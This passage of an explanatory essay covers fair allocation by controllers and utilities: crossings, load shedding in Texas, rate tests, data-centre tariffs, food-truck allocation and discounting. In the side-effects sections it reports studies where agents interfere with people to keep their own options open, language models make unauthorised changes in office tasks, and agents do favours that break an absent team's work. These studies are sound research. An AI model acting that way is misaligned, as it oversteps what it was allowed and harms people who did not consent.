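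The trial did include a limit for busy roads, called "revert at max". When traffic had kept the road signal green for a set maximum time, the crossing went back to green for pedestrians even though vehicles were still coming. Drivers ran substantially more red lights in only five survey periods, all at sites with this setting. Transport for London thought that drivers either believed the signal was faulty or wouldn't accept the delay, and it switched the setting off everywhere.

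This is a reason to be cautious about hard limits, since a red light that drivers ignore is worse for a pedestrian than a long wait. But a limit that applies only when a pedestrian is waiting might work better, because drivers may be more willing to stop for someone they can see than for an empty crossing.

Cyclists were the least understood group in the trial. At most crossings, they ran red lights about as often as before. But red-light running rose sharply at a crossing on Bishopsgate, which had 600 to 1,000 more cyclists per survey period than the other sites. Transport for London turned the new default off there. It now restricts the default to places with no more than 150 cycles an hour, and lists better cycle detection as possible future work.

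The report gives results for buses to the nearest second, but nobody calculated how the change affected cyclists' journey times. This matters because, under the new default, people on the road have to be detected instead of people on foot. Pedestrians no longer have to press a button, but a cyclist whom the sensors miss could face a red light with no button to press.

Some pedestrians still have to press the button. Sounds and a rotating cone or other tactile signal tell blind people when to cross, but these stop six seconds after the light turns green. A blind pedestrian who arrives later has to press the button to restart them, so the default changes less for blind pedestrians than for sighted ones.

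The roll-out since then has been slow. The trial sites cost £554,000 to design and deliver, and TfL said in 2022 that further sites would depend on a long-term funding deal with the government. By March 2025, Ames reported, 21 crossings were using the new default and another 14 were on the way. The computer system that TfL uses to control signal timings covered about 4,200 sets of signals in 2021, more than 100 times as many, though many of those are at junctions, where this technique doesn't apply. In May 2026, TfL (2026) announced a plan for 1,000 new pedestrian crossings by 2031, without mentioning green by default.

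The money for green by default could instead be spent on shortening the wait at signals. Streetsblog USA reported in 2018 that London had adjusted 200 signals the previous year so that people could cross sooner. Such adjustments leave the button in place, but they may help more people if the signals are on busier roads.

### Through-traffic on side streets

Slowing traffic on a main road makes the streets beside it more attractive to drivers. Navigation apps let drivers find shortcuts through these streets without knowing the area. An app typically looks for the fastest route for its user, based largely on the positions and speeds that other drivers' phones report, and it receives no data from people merely because they live along that route.

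Suppose 1,000 drivers an hour need to get across a town. The main road takes 5 minutes plus another minute for every 100 cars on it. A residential street takes 9 minutes plus another minute for every 50 cars.

| Cars per hour on the residential street | Minutes by main road | Minutes by residential street | Total saved by drivers per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 9 | 0 minutes |
| 100 | 14 | 11 | 1,300 minutes |
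| 200 | 13 | 13 | 2,000 minutes |

If every driver follows an app to the fastest route, cars will keep switching to the residential street until both routes take 13 minutes. This saves drivers a total of 2,000 minutes an hour, but sends 200 more cars past the residents' homes.

Now suppose the noise, fumes and danger from each car are as bad for the residents, taken together, as losing 10 minutes. The first 100 cars save drivers 1,300 minutes and do residents harm equivalent to losing 1,000, so they do more good than harm. The second 100 save only 700 minutes and do the same amount of harm. The best of the three options is to stop at 100, but an app can't do that while also giving every user the fastest route, because at that point someone on the main road could save three minutes by switching.

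A town can protect people on side streets without relying on the companies behind navigation apps by closing those streets to through-traffic. In January 2018, Leonia, a small New Jersey borough near the George Washington Bridge, did this on about 60 streets during rush hours. Residents displayed yellow tags in their cars, and drivers who were only passing through risked a $200 fine.

The street closures took away commuters' shortcut, and shopkeepers in the borough complained that customers were staying away. Residents had to display tags to use their own streets without trouble, and their visitors had to explain themselves. A state judge struck down the closures that August.

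People who live on the roads that stay open are the easiest to overlook in such a scheme. In the example, closing the residential street completely would send 200 cars an hour back past the homes on the main road, and every driver would lose two minutes. If a town counts traffic only on the streets it closes, the closure will look like a complete success. A fair before-and-after study would also count vehicles on the main road and in neighbouring towns, and compare the counts with those from similar places that closed no streets, since traffic changes from year to year anyway.

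The town should also count homes. If 50 households live on the side street and 300 live in flats along the main road, moving a car from the side street to the main road exposes six times as many households to it. The extra car may be less noticeable on a road that is already noisy, so the count alone doesn't settle where cars should go. A vote among the people on the side street wouldn't settle it either.

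## Sharing power cuts and electricity costs fairly

Supply and demand on an electricity grid have to match from moment to moment. If too many power plants fail, the grid's operator orders utilities to disconnect some of their customers to reduce the risk that the whole grid collapses. Engineers call this load shedding. The operator sets the total reduction, so if a utility spares one neighbourhood, it has to cut more power to others.

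The controllers in this section are classical optimisation models that don't learn, and control rooms that work from written plans. Their main input is demand in megawatts, which doesn't show who is using the power or how badly they need it.

### How exemptions stop rotation

A utility normally sheds load by switching off a circuit, which can serve hundreds of customers. It later restores that circuit and switches off another. With 10 equal circuits and 2 off at a time, each is off 20% of the time. But a circuit that supplies a hospital may be exempt, and then the others are off for longer.

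| Exempt circuits | Circuits sharing the cuts | Time each of those is dark |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 20% |
| 6 | 4 | 50% |
| 8 | 2 | 100% |

More generally, if a share s of the circuits has to be off and a share e is exempt, each remaining circuit is dark for

s / (1 − e)

of the time. Rotation stops when this reaches 1. A long list of exemptions can cause that, and so can a deep shortage. With 6 circuits exempt, an order to keep 4 off instead of 2 would leave the same four dark until the shortage ended.

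In February 2021, record cold disabled power plants across Texas, and more than 4 million customers lost power at the height of the crisis. *Utility data reveals uneven toll of Texas blackouts* (Skibell and Lee, 2021) reports that utilities were ordered to shed so much load that many cut off some neighbourhoods until the crisis was over. In Austin, 43% of customers had no power on the morning of 16 February. If all circuits were the same size and 57% of them were exempt from cuts, a shortage that deep would keep all the others off, and the utility could not rotate the outages.

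Texas law gives priority to places such as hospitals, police departments and water treatment plants. Because a utility switches whole circuits, everyone on a hospital's circuit keeps their power too. The energy consultant Alison Silverstein told Skibell and Lee that these neighbours are "essentially freeloading", and that circuits without critical customers tend to serve more people on low incomes.

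Households that depend on a medical device can also apply for critical status. But this entitles them only to advance notice of a disconnection (Skibell, 2021, *Texas grid crisis exposes environmental justice rifts*), so the utility can still cut them off even though they have given it input.

In Austin, only 8% of downtown customers lost power, compared with 62% to 77% in two ZIP codes in East Austin, which has historically been home to low-income Black and Latino residents. But nearly all customers in some wealthy suburbs also lost power, and Skibell and Lee found no statistically significant link between income and outages across the whole city. Even in some ZIP codes with a hospital, more than half of customers lost power. The figures cover a single morning, so they can't show who went without power the longest.

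Silverstein and Joshua Rhodes, a grid researcher at the University of Texas, thought smaller circuits would help most. Suppose the utility in the example has one hospital on each of six circuits, and it splits each of its 10 circuits into four. Then only 6 of the 40 smaller circuits need an exemption. The other 34 share the cuts, with 8 off at a time, so each is dark 24% of the time instead of 50%. Smart meters could in principle disconnect homes one by one, but Rhodes said the systems behind them could handle only a couple of thousand requests a day, and Texas would have needed millions.

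### Measuring the Texas blackouts from space

Public data on power cuts usually cover whole counties, and a Texas county can have millions of residents. In *The inequitable distribution of power interruptions during the 2021 Texas winter storm Uri*, Zeal Shah and colleagues (2023) used satellite images of the state's lights at night to map power cuts in much finer detail.

1. They used 13 months of images from before the storm to work out how bright each patch of ground normally was and how much its brightness varied. A patch was about 450 metres across. They left out cloudy patches and nights with a bright moon.
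2. They averaged the usable images from the four nights of 15 to 18 February. Snow reflected so much light that Texas looked twice as bright as usual despite the blackouts, so they corrected for it.
3. They counted a patch as blacked out if it was more than 1.6 standard deviations darker than normal. This threshold gave the best match with the county totals that utilities had reported.
4. They combined the result with a population map and added it up by census block group, an area that typically has fewer than 2,000 people and for which there are figures on race and income.

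The method works fairly well in cities. When the researchers compared it with voltage sensors around Houston, 89% of the squares it marked as blacked out had an outage, but it missed 27% of the squares that had one. It works poorly in the countryside, where there is little light even when the power is on. The satellite passes only once a night, so it can't detect an hour-long cut at midday.

In areas with a high share of minority residents, 33% of people lost power, compared with 18% to 19% in predominantly white areas. Across their analyses, Zeal Shah and colleagues estimated that minority areas were 1.5 to 3 times as likely to lose power.

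Income made little difference in the raw figures, with 22% to 24% of people losing power at every income level. But among areas in the same county with similar minority shares, the odds of losing power rose by about 7.8% for each extra $10,000 of median household income. If richer areas also tend to be whiter, the effects of income and minority share may cancel out in the raw figures.

One version of their model predicts that 70% to 80% of people in the wealthiest high-minority areas would lose power, compared with 30% to 35% in the wealthiest white ones. The average for all high-minority areas was only 33%, so there can't be many such wealthy high-minority areas, and the prediction for them deserves little weight.

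An earlier estimate published by the Rockefeller Foundation showed a larger gap, with 47% of people in high-minority areas losing power and 10% to 11% in predominantly white ones, a ratio of more than four. The National Center for Disaster Preparedness' *Disaster Response and Equity* repeats that figure. It also cites a study by researchers at Columbia and Stanford, which found that Black households had 1.7 times the odds of white households of being without power for at least 24 consecutive hours. A University of Houston survey found a much smaller gap, with 72% of Black and Latino respondents losing power and 66% of white respondents. These studies measure different things, but all found that minority residents or areas fared worse. The ratio of more than four is the outlier, and the foundation itself funded the later paper that replaced it with a smaller one.

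### What a correlation can establish

Oncor, the utility that serves Dallas, told Skibell that it had chosen where to cut power based only on critical infrastructure and engineering. It had planned to rotate the cuts, but the size of the order prevented that.

Zeal Shah and colleagues tested part of this explanation. Areas containing a critical facility had 16% lower odds of losing power, which is too small a difference to account for the racial gap. This doesn't quite refute the utilities' explanation. The researchers checked whether an area contains a hospital, but control rooms consider whether it shares a circuit with one, and circuits don't follow census boundaries.

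The satellite study establishes that the burden fell unequally on different areas, but it doesn't establish why, or claim to. The gap shrank considerably in comparisons of areas within the same county, so part of it comes from which counties were hit hardest. Older or neglected equipment may have failed more often in some places, or utilities may have shed more load there. The data describe areas, so they can't show whether minority households lost power more often than white households on the same street.

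None of these explanations requires anyone to have intended the result. Austin's council created a "Negro District" east of downtown in 1928, and local officials trace the shortage of hospitals and similar facilities there to that history of segregation. An engineer who had never looked at a map of race or income could still cut power to East Austin just by following the list of exempt circuits. "Engineering considerations alone" is a good answer to an accusation of prejudice, but it does little to answer the complaint that nobody considered who would bear the cuts. Tyson Slocum of the watchdog group Public Citizen made roughly this objection at the time, pointing out that Texas had no explicit equity standards for rolling blackouts.

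To tell these explanations apart, an investigator would need a record of which circuits each utility switched off, when, for how long and why. Texas did not require utilities to publish this. Better satellite images can't provide it either, because a street looks just as dark whether a power line snapped or the utility switched off the circuit.

### Minimum loss, caps and weights

A utility that wants to share power cuts fairly has to define fairness in its planning software. Suppose it has to cut power for 12 hours in total, divided however it likes between a shopping district and a housing estate. An hour without power costs the shops $10,000 and the estate $8,000.

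| Rule | Hours dark, shops | Hours dark, estate | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the total loss as small as possible | 0 | 12 | $96,000 |
| Same, but nobody is dark for more than 8 hours | 4 | 8 | $104,000 |
| Count the estate's losses 1.5 times | 12 | 0 | $120,000 |
| Use both the cap and the weight | 8 | 4 | $112,000 |

de Carvalho, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness for distribution network operations and planning*, use the term "price of fairness" for the efficiency that a planner gives up to get a fairer outcome. In this example the cap costs an extra 8% and the weight an extra 25%. The weight also moves all 12 hours from one district to the other, because the example leaves out the extra harm that later hours do.

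Sundar, Deka and Bent (2023) warn in *Fairly Extreme* that a plan with the smallest total loss may put most of the burden on a few customers. Who they are sometimes depends on where they live. Power for a remote village travels further, so more of it is lost as heat. *Equity-aware Load Shedding Optimization* (2024) points out that software designed to minimise these line losses will therefore tend to cut off remote customers first, although its objective does not refer to them.

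The choice of what to cap matters. *Equitable Networked Microgrid Topology Reconfiguration for Wildfire Risk Mitigation* (2024) limits each area to a fixed share of all the load shed, such as 20%. An area that loses 25 MWh out of 100 exceeds this limit, but the utility could comply by cutting another 25 MWh from other areas, since 25 is 20% of 125. A limit on the hours each area goes without power doesn't have this loophole.

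"Equal" is ambiguous too, since it can refer to the length of the cuts or the amount of energy withheld. *Optimal Rotational Load Shedding via Bilinear Integer Programming* (2018) simulates a utility that cuts off each zone for an hour in turn, which costs 29% more than the cheapest schedule. The paper also tries withholding the same amount of energy from every zone, which gives zones with high demand fewer cuts. A zone that uses 50 MW would then be dark for twice as long as one that uses 100 MW, so a district of small flats would go without power for longer than one with the same number of large houses.

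A measure of fairness can also take account of who has already lost power. Kody, West and Molzahn (2022) use such a measure in *Sharing the Load* to plan several days of deliberate shutoffs, which utilities impose in dangerous weather so that their lines don't start wildfires. They first limit fire risk, because a fairer plan could otherwise keep a dangerous line live. A single number then sets how much fairness counts against the total loss of power.

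### The cost of fairness in recent models

It is easy to give vulnerable people extra weight in the wrong place. Greenough, Murakami and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal SVI-Weighted PSPS Decisions with Decision-Dependent Outage Uncertainty*, also model wildfire shutoffs, on a test network with 38 transmission lines. The risk from a live line is

chance of starting a fire × expected damage × vulnerability of the places it crosses,

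and the total across all live lines must stay below a limit. Suppose two lines each have a 1% chance of starting a fire that burns 1,000 acres. One crosses a district with a vulnerability score of 0.9 and the other a district scoring 0.3, so their risks are 9 and 3. With a limit of 5, only the second line can stay on.

The vulnerable district is therefore safer from fire, but its line is switched off, and its residents may lose power if no other line can supply them. The model values the harm from lost power at the same $5,000 per MWh for everyone. Greenough and colleagues don't report a separate price of fairness. Their headline saving of 1% comes from allowing for errors in the fire forecast.

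Repair crews are scarce after a storm. *Human-Aware Power Restoration for Fair Outage Experience in Distribution Systems* (Dehghani, Salimi and Nazaripouya, 2026) compares two ways of dividing a region among five crews. Sending each crew to the faults nearest its depot gave one crew 116 faults and another 58. Drawing the boundaries to equalize the crews' expected workloads gave each crew between 86 and 95.

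With the new boundaries, the average wait in the slowest area fell by about seven minutes, from 4.55 hours to 4.43, and in the fastest area it rose from 3.99 hours to 4.19. The gap between areas shrank by more than half, mostly because the best-served customers waited longer. About 2% of demand went unserved over 30 days, compared with 12% under the old boundaries, so evening out the waits doesn't seem to have made service worse overall. That is plausible when one crew has twice as much work as another, because balancing the work also keeps crews from being idle. But the paper also reports standard deviations of 2.9 and 6.0 hours for these waits, which can't be right for averages that differ by less than an hour, so the results need checking.

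In *Restoring Power Fairly*, Mao, Mehrani and colleagues (2026) simulated the first 24 hours after a disaster on a standard test network with six broken lines and ten repair workers. The cheapest plan repaired the lines that would restore the most demand, and it left one small area with no generators of its own completely without power for 17 hours.

| Plan | Extra cost | Reduction in power delivered |
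|---|---|---|
| Cheapest | None | None |
| Do the best possible for the worst-served place | 52% | 5.8% |
| Other plans that balance service between places | 54% to 88% | 6% to 10% |
| Balance service, with extra cost limited to between 25% and 50% | 8.6% | 1% |

The plan that put the worst-served place first cut that area's blackout to 10 hours. The 52% rise in cost is an increase in a fairly small number, because the cost is largely unserved demand and every plan serves most of the demand. A modest loss of power therefore raises the cost by a large percentage. The 8.6% plan may be the most attractive. It closes a little under half of the gap between the cheapest plan and the best possible one for the worst-served place, by Mao and colleagues' measure of fairness.

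Giving full priority to the worst-served place cost less than some of the compromises. This can happen because the fairness measures are based on the fraction of demand each place receives, whatever its size, while the cost depends on the total amount of power. Two plans can therefore be about equally fair but differ a lot in cost. When Mao and colleagues gave every place the same demand, a fairer plan never cost less.

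They also tried weighting each place's lost hours by its vulnerability. The vulnerability scores were random numbers from 1 to 5, so the results don't describe real communities, but they show how weights and minimum guarantees interact. A plan that considered only the weighted losses cost 76.4% more than the cheapest plan and left one place with much less power than it could have had. Guaranteeing every place at least 75% of the service it would get under a balanced plan fixed this, and raised the extra cost only to 76.5%. A utility that weights vulnerable areas should probably add such a guarantee by default.

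However, no weight can deliver electricity to an area whose only line is broken. In the simulation, that area's blackout got shorter only because a crew repaired its line sooner.

All the percentages also depend on the value of a lost unit of electricity, which Mao and colleagues set at $2,000 per MWh for everyone. An hour-long power cut then counts as $6 for a house that would have used 3 kW and $2 for a flat that would have used 1 kW, even if the flat is colder. Part of the apparent cost of fairness is therefore the cost of correcting the assumption that a lost unit matters equally to everyone.

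### Customers who don't join a programme

A utility can avoid some power cuts by paying customers to use less electricity when supply is short, an arrangement called demand response. In California, the participants used to be mainly large factories that agreed to shut down in an emergency, but households can now volunteer too. The money comes from electricity rates, so people who never volunteered also help pay for it.

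California's Standard Practice Manual, which sets out how to judge such programmes, includes a test of their effect on rates. CPUC's *2016 Demand Response Cost Effectiveness Protocols* (2016), from the state's utility regulator, calls it the Ratepayer Impact Measure, also known as the non-participants test. The test subtracts a programme's running costs, incentive payments and the utility's lost revenue from what the programme saves the utility.

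A programme might cut participants' bills by $100,000, cost $10,000 to run and save the utility $70,000 on supply, while paying no incentives and costing participants nothing to join. The manual has four tests, each from a different perspective, according to a CPUC summary.

| Test | Perspective | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Participant | People who join | $100,000 gain |
| Program Administrator Cost | The utility running it | $60,000 gain |
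| Total Resource Cost | The utility and its customers together | $60,000 gain |
| Ratepayer Impact Measure | Everyone who pays rates | $40,000 loss |

The participants used to pay $100,000 for electricity that cost $70,000 to supply. The other $30,000 went towards things like poles and wires, which cost the same even if the participants use less electricity. Somebody still has to pay that $30,000, plus the $10,000 for running the programme. If the utility recovers all $40,000 from 20,000 other customers, each will pay an extra $2 a year.

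The obvious objection to the test is that it rejects a programme that leaves customers as a group $60,000 better off. Much of the "loss" is also a transfer, because the poles and wires are already there and the programme only changes who pays for them.

The test can also favour waste, because it counts revenue from extra sales as a benefit. If the utility spent $10,000 persuading people to buy another $100,000 of electricity that cost $70,000 to supply, the programme would pass by $20,000, whether or not anyone needed the electricity.

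But dropping the test altogether would hide an effect on people who had no part in the decision. A tenant who can't join a programme because it requires new heating equipment may still have to help pay for the programme. The tenant is then an affected party without input to the programme, though a consumer advocate may raise the point when the regulator sets rates.

The *National Standard Practice Manual For Benefit-Cost Analysis of Distributed Energy Resources* (Woolf, Lane and colleagues, 2026) sensibly suggests that American regulators treat these as separate questions. A benefit-cost analysis estimates whether total costs will rise or fall, ignoring money already spent. A separate analysis of rates and bills estimates how much participants and non-participants will each pay. Another can cover particular groups, such as people on low incomes. A regulator can then approve the $60,000 gain,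 see that it costs other customers $2 a year each, and decide whether to do something about it. With 400 other customers instead of 20,000, the cost would be $100 a year each, and the regulator might well want to redesign the programme.

The California protocols are less careful about the people who do take part. They let utilities assume that any voluntary programme benefits its participants, since people wouldn't join otherwise. That is reasonable for people who sign up, but the protocols also count a programme as voluntary if it enrols a whole class of customers automatically and lets them opt out. Utilities can therefore assume that a customer who never opened the letter about the programme chose to join and benefited from it.

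### When the new customer is a data centre

A data centre raises the same question by adding demand instead of reducing it. If it pays more than it costs to connect and supply, the surplus helps pay for the existing poles and wires, which benefits other customers. Those customers make up the difference if the data centre pays less.

Suppose a data centre needs new lines and substations that will cost the utility $50 million a year for 20 years. The utility expects the data centre to pay $60 million a year in network charges, which depend on how much electricity it uses.

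| What the data centre does | It pays each year | Effect on other customers |
|---|---|---|
| Uses as much as it planned | $60 million | Save $10 million |
| Uses half as much | $30 million | Pay $20 million |
| Closes | Nothing | Pay $50 million |

If a million households share the cost, each pays $20 a year in the second case and $50 in the third. These households carry most of the risk that the forecast is wrong, although they had no say in it.

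A regulator can move that risk back to the data centre with a minimum charge. If the data centre has to pay for at least 90% of the electricity it planned to use, the utility will get $54 million a year even when half the machines are idle. The contract also has to last long enough, because a 10-year contract for equipment that takes 20 years to pay off leaves households at risk of covering the cost in the second decade. A minimum charge is worth little if the company goes bankrupt, but a deposit or a guarantee from a larger parent company would help.

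Minimum charges deal only with the cost of the network. A large new buyer can also push up the wholesale price of electricity, which Woolf and colleagues' manual lists among the impacts a regulator should consider. If households buy 10 million MWh a year and the price rises by $2 per MWh, they pay another $20 million, even though the data centre has paid for its own lines. To prevent this, a regulator could require the company to pay for new power plants, but that works only if the plants are ready by the time the data centre starts up.

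Household bills alone can't show whether any of this has happened, because they also rise with fuel prices and storm repairs. Comparing places with and without data centres therefore runs into the same difficulty as the satellite study of Texas. A regulator can learn more from the utility's accounts by comparing what the utility spent to serve the data centre with what the data centre paid. If the contract is confidential, households and their advocates can't make that comparison themselves.

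A data centre could also agree to switch off first in a shortage. If it uses as much power as two of the ten circuits in the earlier example, switching it off would satisfy an order to keep two circuits off, and no household would have to lose power. The agreement should explicitly require the data centre to switch off first and to have its own circuit. If it shared one with a hospital, the utility couldn't switch it off without cutting off the hospital too.

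## Leaving enough for future users

If a data centre's contract ends after 10 years but its substation takes 20 to pay off, some of the households that cover the remaining cost will have moved to the area after the utility signed the contract, and a few of the people in them will have been born after that.

Most people who arrive while a controller is running already exist, and an operator can forecast their number from past arrivals. People born long after today's decisions are harder to forecast, and it is less clear what anyone owes them.

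### A food truck with four stops

In *Sequential Fair Allocation*, Sinclair, Jain and colleagues (2021) study a problem they learned about from a food bank in New York State. A truck visits a fixed series of sites, such as soup kitchens and nursing homes. At each one, the operator sees how many people have come and decides how much to give them, without knowing how many are waiting at later stops. People at the last stop give no input until the truck arrives, when it may already be empty.

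Suppose a truck carries 100 units of food to four stops. Each person could use 2 units, and between 15 and 25 people come to each stop. Today 22, 18, 25 and 15 people come, or 80 in total. An operator who had known this in advance would have given everyone 1.25 units.

| Rule | Stop 1 | Stop 2 | Stop 3 | Stop 4 | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serve everyone in full on arrival | 2 | 2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
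| Reserve an equal share for everyone who might come | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| Reserve 1 unit each, but give 1.25 when it is safe | 1 | 1.25 | 1 | 1.25 | 11.75 |
| Reserve 1 unit each, but give 1.5 when it is safe | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 3.5 |

The first four columns of numbers show units per person. Serving in full leaves 15 people with nothing. The equal share gives everyone the same amount, but it is calculated for 100 people, so a fifth of the food stays on the truck.

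The last two rules give the higher share only if the truck would still have 1 unit for everyone who could come later. If the higher share is 1.5, giving it to the 22 people at the first stop would leave 67 units for up to 75 later people, so those 22 people get 1 unit each. At the second stop, 18 people can have 1.5 each, because that leaves 51 units for at most 50 people.

These are simplified versions of an algorithm by Sinclair and colleagues, who also prove that no rule can escape the trade-off. They define envy as the largest gap between what one person gets and what someone else gets, and waste as whatever is left at the end. Over T stops, a rule that keeps envy below L will sometimes leave waste of at least roughly

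min(√T, 1/L),

multiplied by a constant that depends on the problem. Halving the permitted gap therefore about doubles the unavoidable waste, until it reaches the level of √T. Their algorithm comes close to this limit.

The amount to hold back after each stop is

lower share × (expected later arrivals + safety margin).

If turnouts at different stops vary independently, high and low ones partly cancel out. The margin that protects late arrivals then needs to grow only with the square root of the number of stops left, so over a long run it can be a fairly small share of expected turnout. Suppose turnout at each stop averages 20 people with a standard deviation of 4, and the operator wants a margin of two standard deviations of the total. With four stops to go, the margin is 16 people on top of 80, or 20%. With 100 stops to go, it is 80 on top of 2,000, or 4%.

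But a cold snap or a factory closure could send more people to every stop at once, and those increases don't cancel out. The algorithm allows the operator to update the forecast as the truck goes round, which can reduce this problem.

Sinclair and colleagues tested the algorithm only in simulations, some of which used the average and spread of 2019 attendance at the food bank's sites. The largest site, in the town of Avoca, drew about 315 people per visit, while a housing complex for older people drew about 26. The algorithm left less food over than a fixed equal share did. But attendance records can understate need, just as counts of people crossing a dangerous road can. Someone who found an empty truck last year may not come this year, and the algorithm will then reserve less for that stop.

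### Stock that comes back

Food that keeps isn't wasted if it can go on the next truck. *Sequential Fair Allocation With Replenishments* (Onyeze, Sinclair and colleagues, 2025) models a store that can hold M units and receives deliveries of unpredictable size. The store loses any stock that doesn't fit and has to buy more from outside when it runs out.

If everyone always gets the same share, the lowest achievable loss from these overflows and shortages falls in proportion to 1/M, so doubling the store halves it. But if shares can differ by a small amount Δ, the operator can give slightly more when stock is high and slightly less when it is low. The loss then falls exponentially as Δ × M rises. Ignoring constants, if one store cuts the loss to a tenth, a store twice as large cuts it to a hundredth.

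A neighbourhood battery could work this way. Each household would get a little less power when the battery is low, so the battery would run out far less often. The result is less reassuring for an aquifer, because the model assumes the operator can always buy whatever is missing. If nobody can supply replacement water, people who come when the wells are dry go without.

### Keeping later tasks possible

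The truck's operator knows that later arrivals will want food. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, propose a method for an agent that doesn't know what anyone will want later. It gives the agent extra reward for leaving the world in a state where many possible tasks can still be done. When the current task ends, the extra reward is

β Σ F(i) γⁿ,

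where F(i) is the probability that task i comes next, n is the number of steps that task would take, and γ is a number slightly below 1. A task that has become impossible adds nothing. The constant β sets how much future tasks count, and the researchers made it as large as they could without stopping the agent from finishing its current task. An agent that breaks a vase on its way across a room loses the reward for every later task that needs the vase, such as putting flowers in it.

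A simpler method rewards the agent for being able to return to where it started. This fails when the task itself is irreversible. An agent making an omelette has to break eggs, so it loses the whole reward and has no further reason to avoid setting fire to the kitchen. With the future-tasks method, the agent loses more reward for the fire than for the eggs because the fire rules out more tasks.

But the basic form of the method has a flaw, which is that it can lead an agent to interfere with people to keep its own options open. In one test, a dish of sushi moved along a conveyor belt towards a person who would eat it. No future task could involve the dish once it was eaten, so the agent went out of its way to take it off the belt.

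To prevent this, Krakovna and colleagues compare the agent's position with a baseline, meaning what would have happened by default, for example if the agent had done nothing. In a predictable world, the reward for each future task becomes

min(γⁿ, γᵐ),

where m is the number of steps the task would take from the baseline. The sushi would have been eaten anyway, so saving it earns nothing, and the agent leaves it alone.

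The baseline for comparison has to start at the beginning of the task. Suppose an agent opens the front door to go to the shop, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it. If the baseline restarts at every step, the broken vase becomes part of the default once the door is open, and the agent has no reason to close the door. If the baseline starts before the door is opened, it still includes an intact vase. The choice of starting point also matters for a pump whose effect on a neighbour's well shows up years later.

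In the gridworld tests, only the version with a baseline avoided both side effects and interference in every environment where the researchers could compute it exactly. In a puzzle with two boxes, the agent with the baseline avoided getting either box stuck, while agents without the extra reward left both stuck. A neural-network approximation, which larger problems require, was less reliable, averaging about one side effect per attempt in a puzzle with three boxes.

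Anyone who uses the method to protect future users must choose a baseline, which Krakovna and colleagues leave open. If today's pumping will empty an aquifer by 2050 and a new controller treats that as the default, it gets no reward for saving the water. For a controller that runs all the pumps, a sensible baseline would be the aquifer with those pumps off. But towns need water, so someone must also decide how much decline from that baseline is acceptable.

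The other problem is that the method preserves only the agent's own ability to do later tasks. Alamdari and colleagues make this criticism, and *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) repeats it. A controller with a well 100 metres deep could still complete every delivery after the water had dropped below its neighbours' 40-metre wells. To protect the neighbours, its reward would have to include what they can do with their own wells.

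### Later work on side effects

A related method, attainable utility preservation, penalises an agent for changing its ability to achieve a set of other goals. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) tested it with a single program-generated extra goal in SafeLife, a game with randomly generated levels where side effects can spread over time. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the method's fixed penalty with one that adjusts during use, which gives formal guarantees about how often violations occur. Both papers build on a method that measures the agent's own abilities, so neither solves the problem of the 40-metre wells on its own.

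Side effects also occur in ordinary office work. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 language models on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. In 15.2% of runs, the model made a change that its instructions didn't authorise, such as replying to the wrong email. Many of these cases involved ambiguous requests, where the model should have asked a question first. When the request was clear, 4.1% of successful runs still included an unauthorised change. The test checked whether changes were authorised, so it doesn't show how much harm they would have done.

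*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studies a case closer to that of future users, because the people at risk are absent. AI agents working on shared code could do each other favours, some of which would break the work of a team that wasn't there. A penalty for harming that team cut the harmful share of risky favours from 43.9% to 24.1%, but it also lowered the overall rate of favours from 77.5% to 70.5%. Automatic checks that identified which edit had broken something cut the harmful share to 20.7% and raised the rate of favours to 87%.

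That is encouraging for software, where a test can reveal the damage within minutes, but damage to an aquifer may not show until the people responsible have retired.

### What a loss in fifty years counts for

Operators that plan decades ahead usually discount the future, which means counting a later cost or benefit as less than the same amount today. At a discount rate r, a loss of L in t years counts as

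L / (1 + r)ᵗ.

| When a loss of 100 occurs | At 3% a year | At 7% a year |
|---|---|---|
| In 10 years | 74.4 | 50.8 |
| In 50 years | 22.8 | 3.4 |
| In 100 years | 5.2 | 0.1 |

Raising the discount rate from 3% to 7% makes a loss 50 years from now count for less than a sixth as much. A planner can therefore decide whether to protect an aquifer just by choosing the rate.

There are good reasons to discount money. If savings grow by 3% a year after inflation, £22.80 put aside now will pay a £100 repair bill in 50 years, so spending £50 today to prevent that bill would be wasteful. This assumes that someone does put the money aside, and that money can replace what was lost.

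Future people may also be richer, in which case an extra pound will do them less good. The Ramsey equation, which Hilary Greaves discusses in a survey of the ethics of discounting, combines this reason with a more controversial one:

r = δ + ηg.

Here g is the yearly growth in what people consume, and η measures how quickly extra money becomes less valuable as people get richer. If g is 2% and η is 1, people in 50 years will be 2.7 times as rich, and an extra pound will do them 37% as much good as it does people today. But g could be negative in a farming valley whose wells have run dry, and a future loss would then count for more than an equal present one.

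The controversial part is δ, the rate of pure time preference. It reduces the weight of people's welfare simply because they live later. If δ alone were 3% a year, one death today would count for about as much as four deaths 50 years from now.

Defenders of pure time preference argue that most people care more about the near future and that a democratic government should respect this. They also argue that people owe more to those close to them, and that without discounting, the interests of countless later generations would require enormous sacrifices now.

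The first argument isn't very convincing when somebody else bears the loss. Preferring to have my own dinner sooner doesn't entitle me to take yours. Closeness can justify favouring your own grandchildren over strangers, but it doesn't explain why a stranger in 2076 should count for less than a stranger today. The worry about enormous sacrifices is more serious, but a limit on what each generation must give up would address it. Discounting also weakens the case for protecting later people even when that would require almost no sacrifice.

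Frank Ramsey, the equation's namesake, considered pure time preference ethically indefensible. A small discount for the chance that nobody will be around is easier to defend. If that chance is 0.1% a year, a loss in 50 years should count for about 5% less, whereas a 3% rate would make it count for more than 75% less.

In *Does a Discount Rate Measure the Costs of Climate Change?*, Tarsney (2017) rejects both justifications for discounting in climate policy. He concludes that over such long and uncertain periods, a discount rate is at best a poor proxy for what it is meant to represent. A planner managing an aquifer could discount the cost of pumps and pipes but require the same minimum water level in 2030 and 2080.

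Learned controllers also discount, often much more steeply than any economist would. The factor γ in their rewards is commonly around 0.99 per step. If each step is a day, a loss one year away counts for

0.99³⁶⁵ = 2.6%

of the same loss today. To match a rate of 3% a year, γ would have to be about 0.99992. An engineer who picks 0.99 because it makes training easier may not realise that the choice nearly removes next year's users from the objective.

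### People who would not otherwise exist

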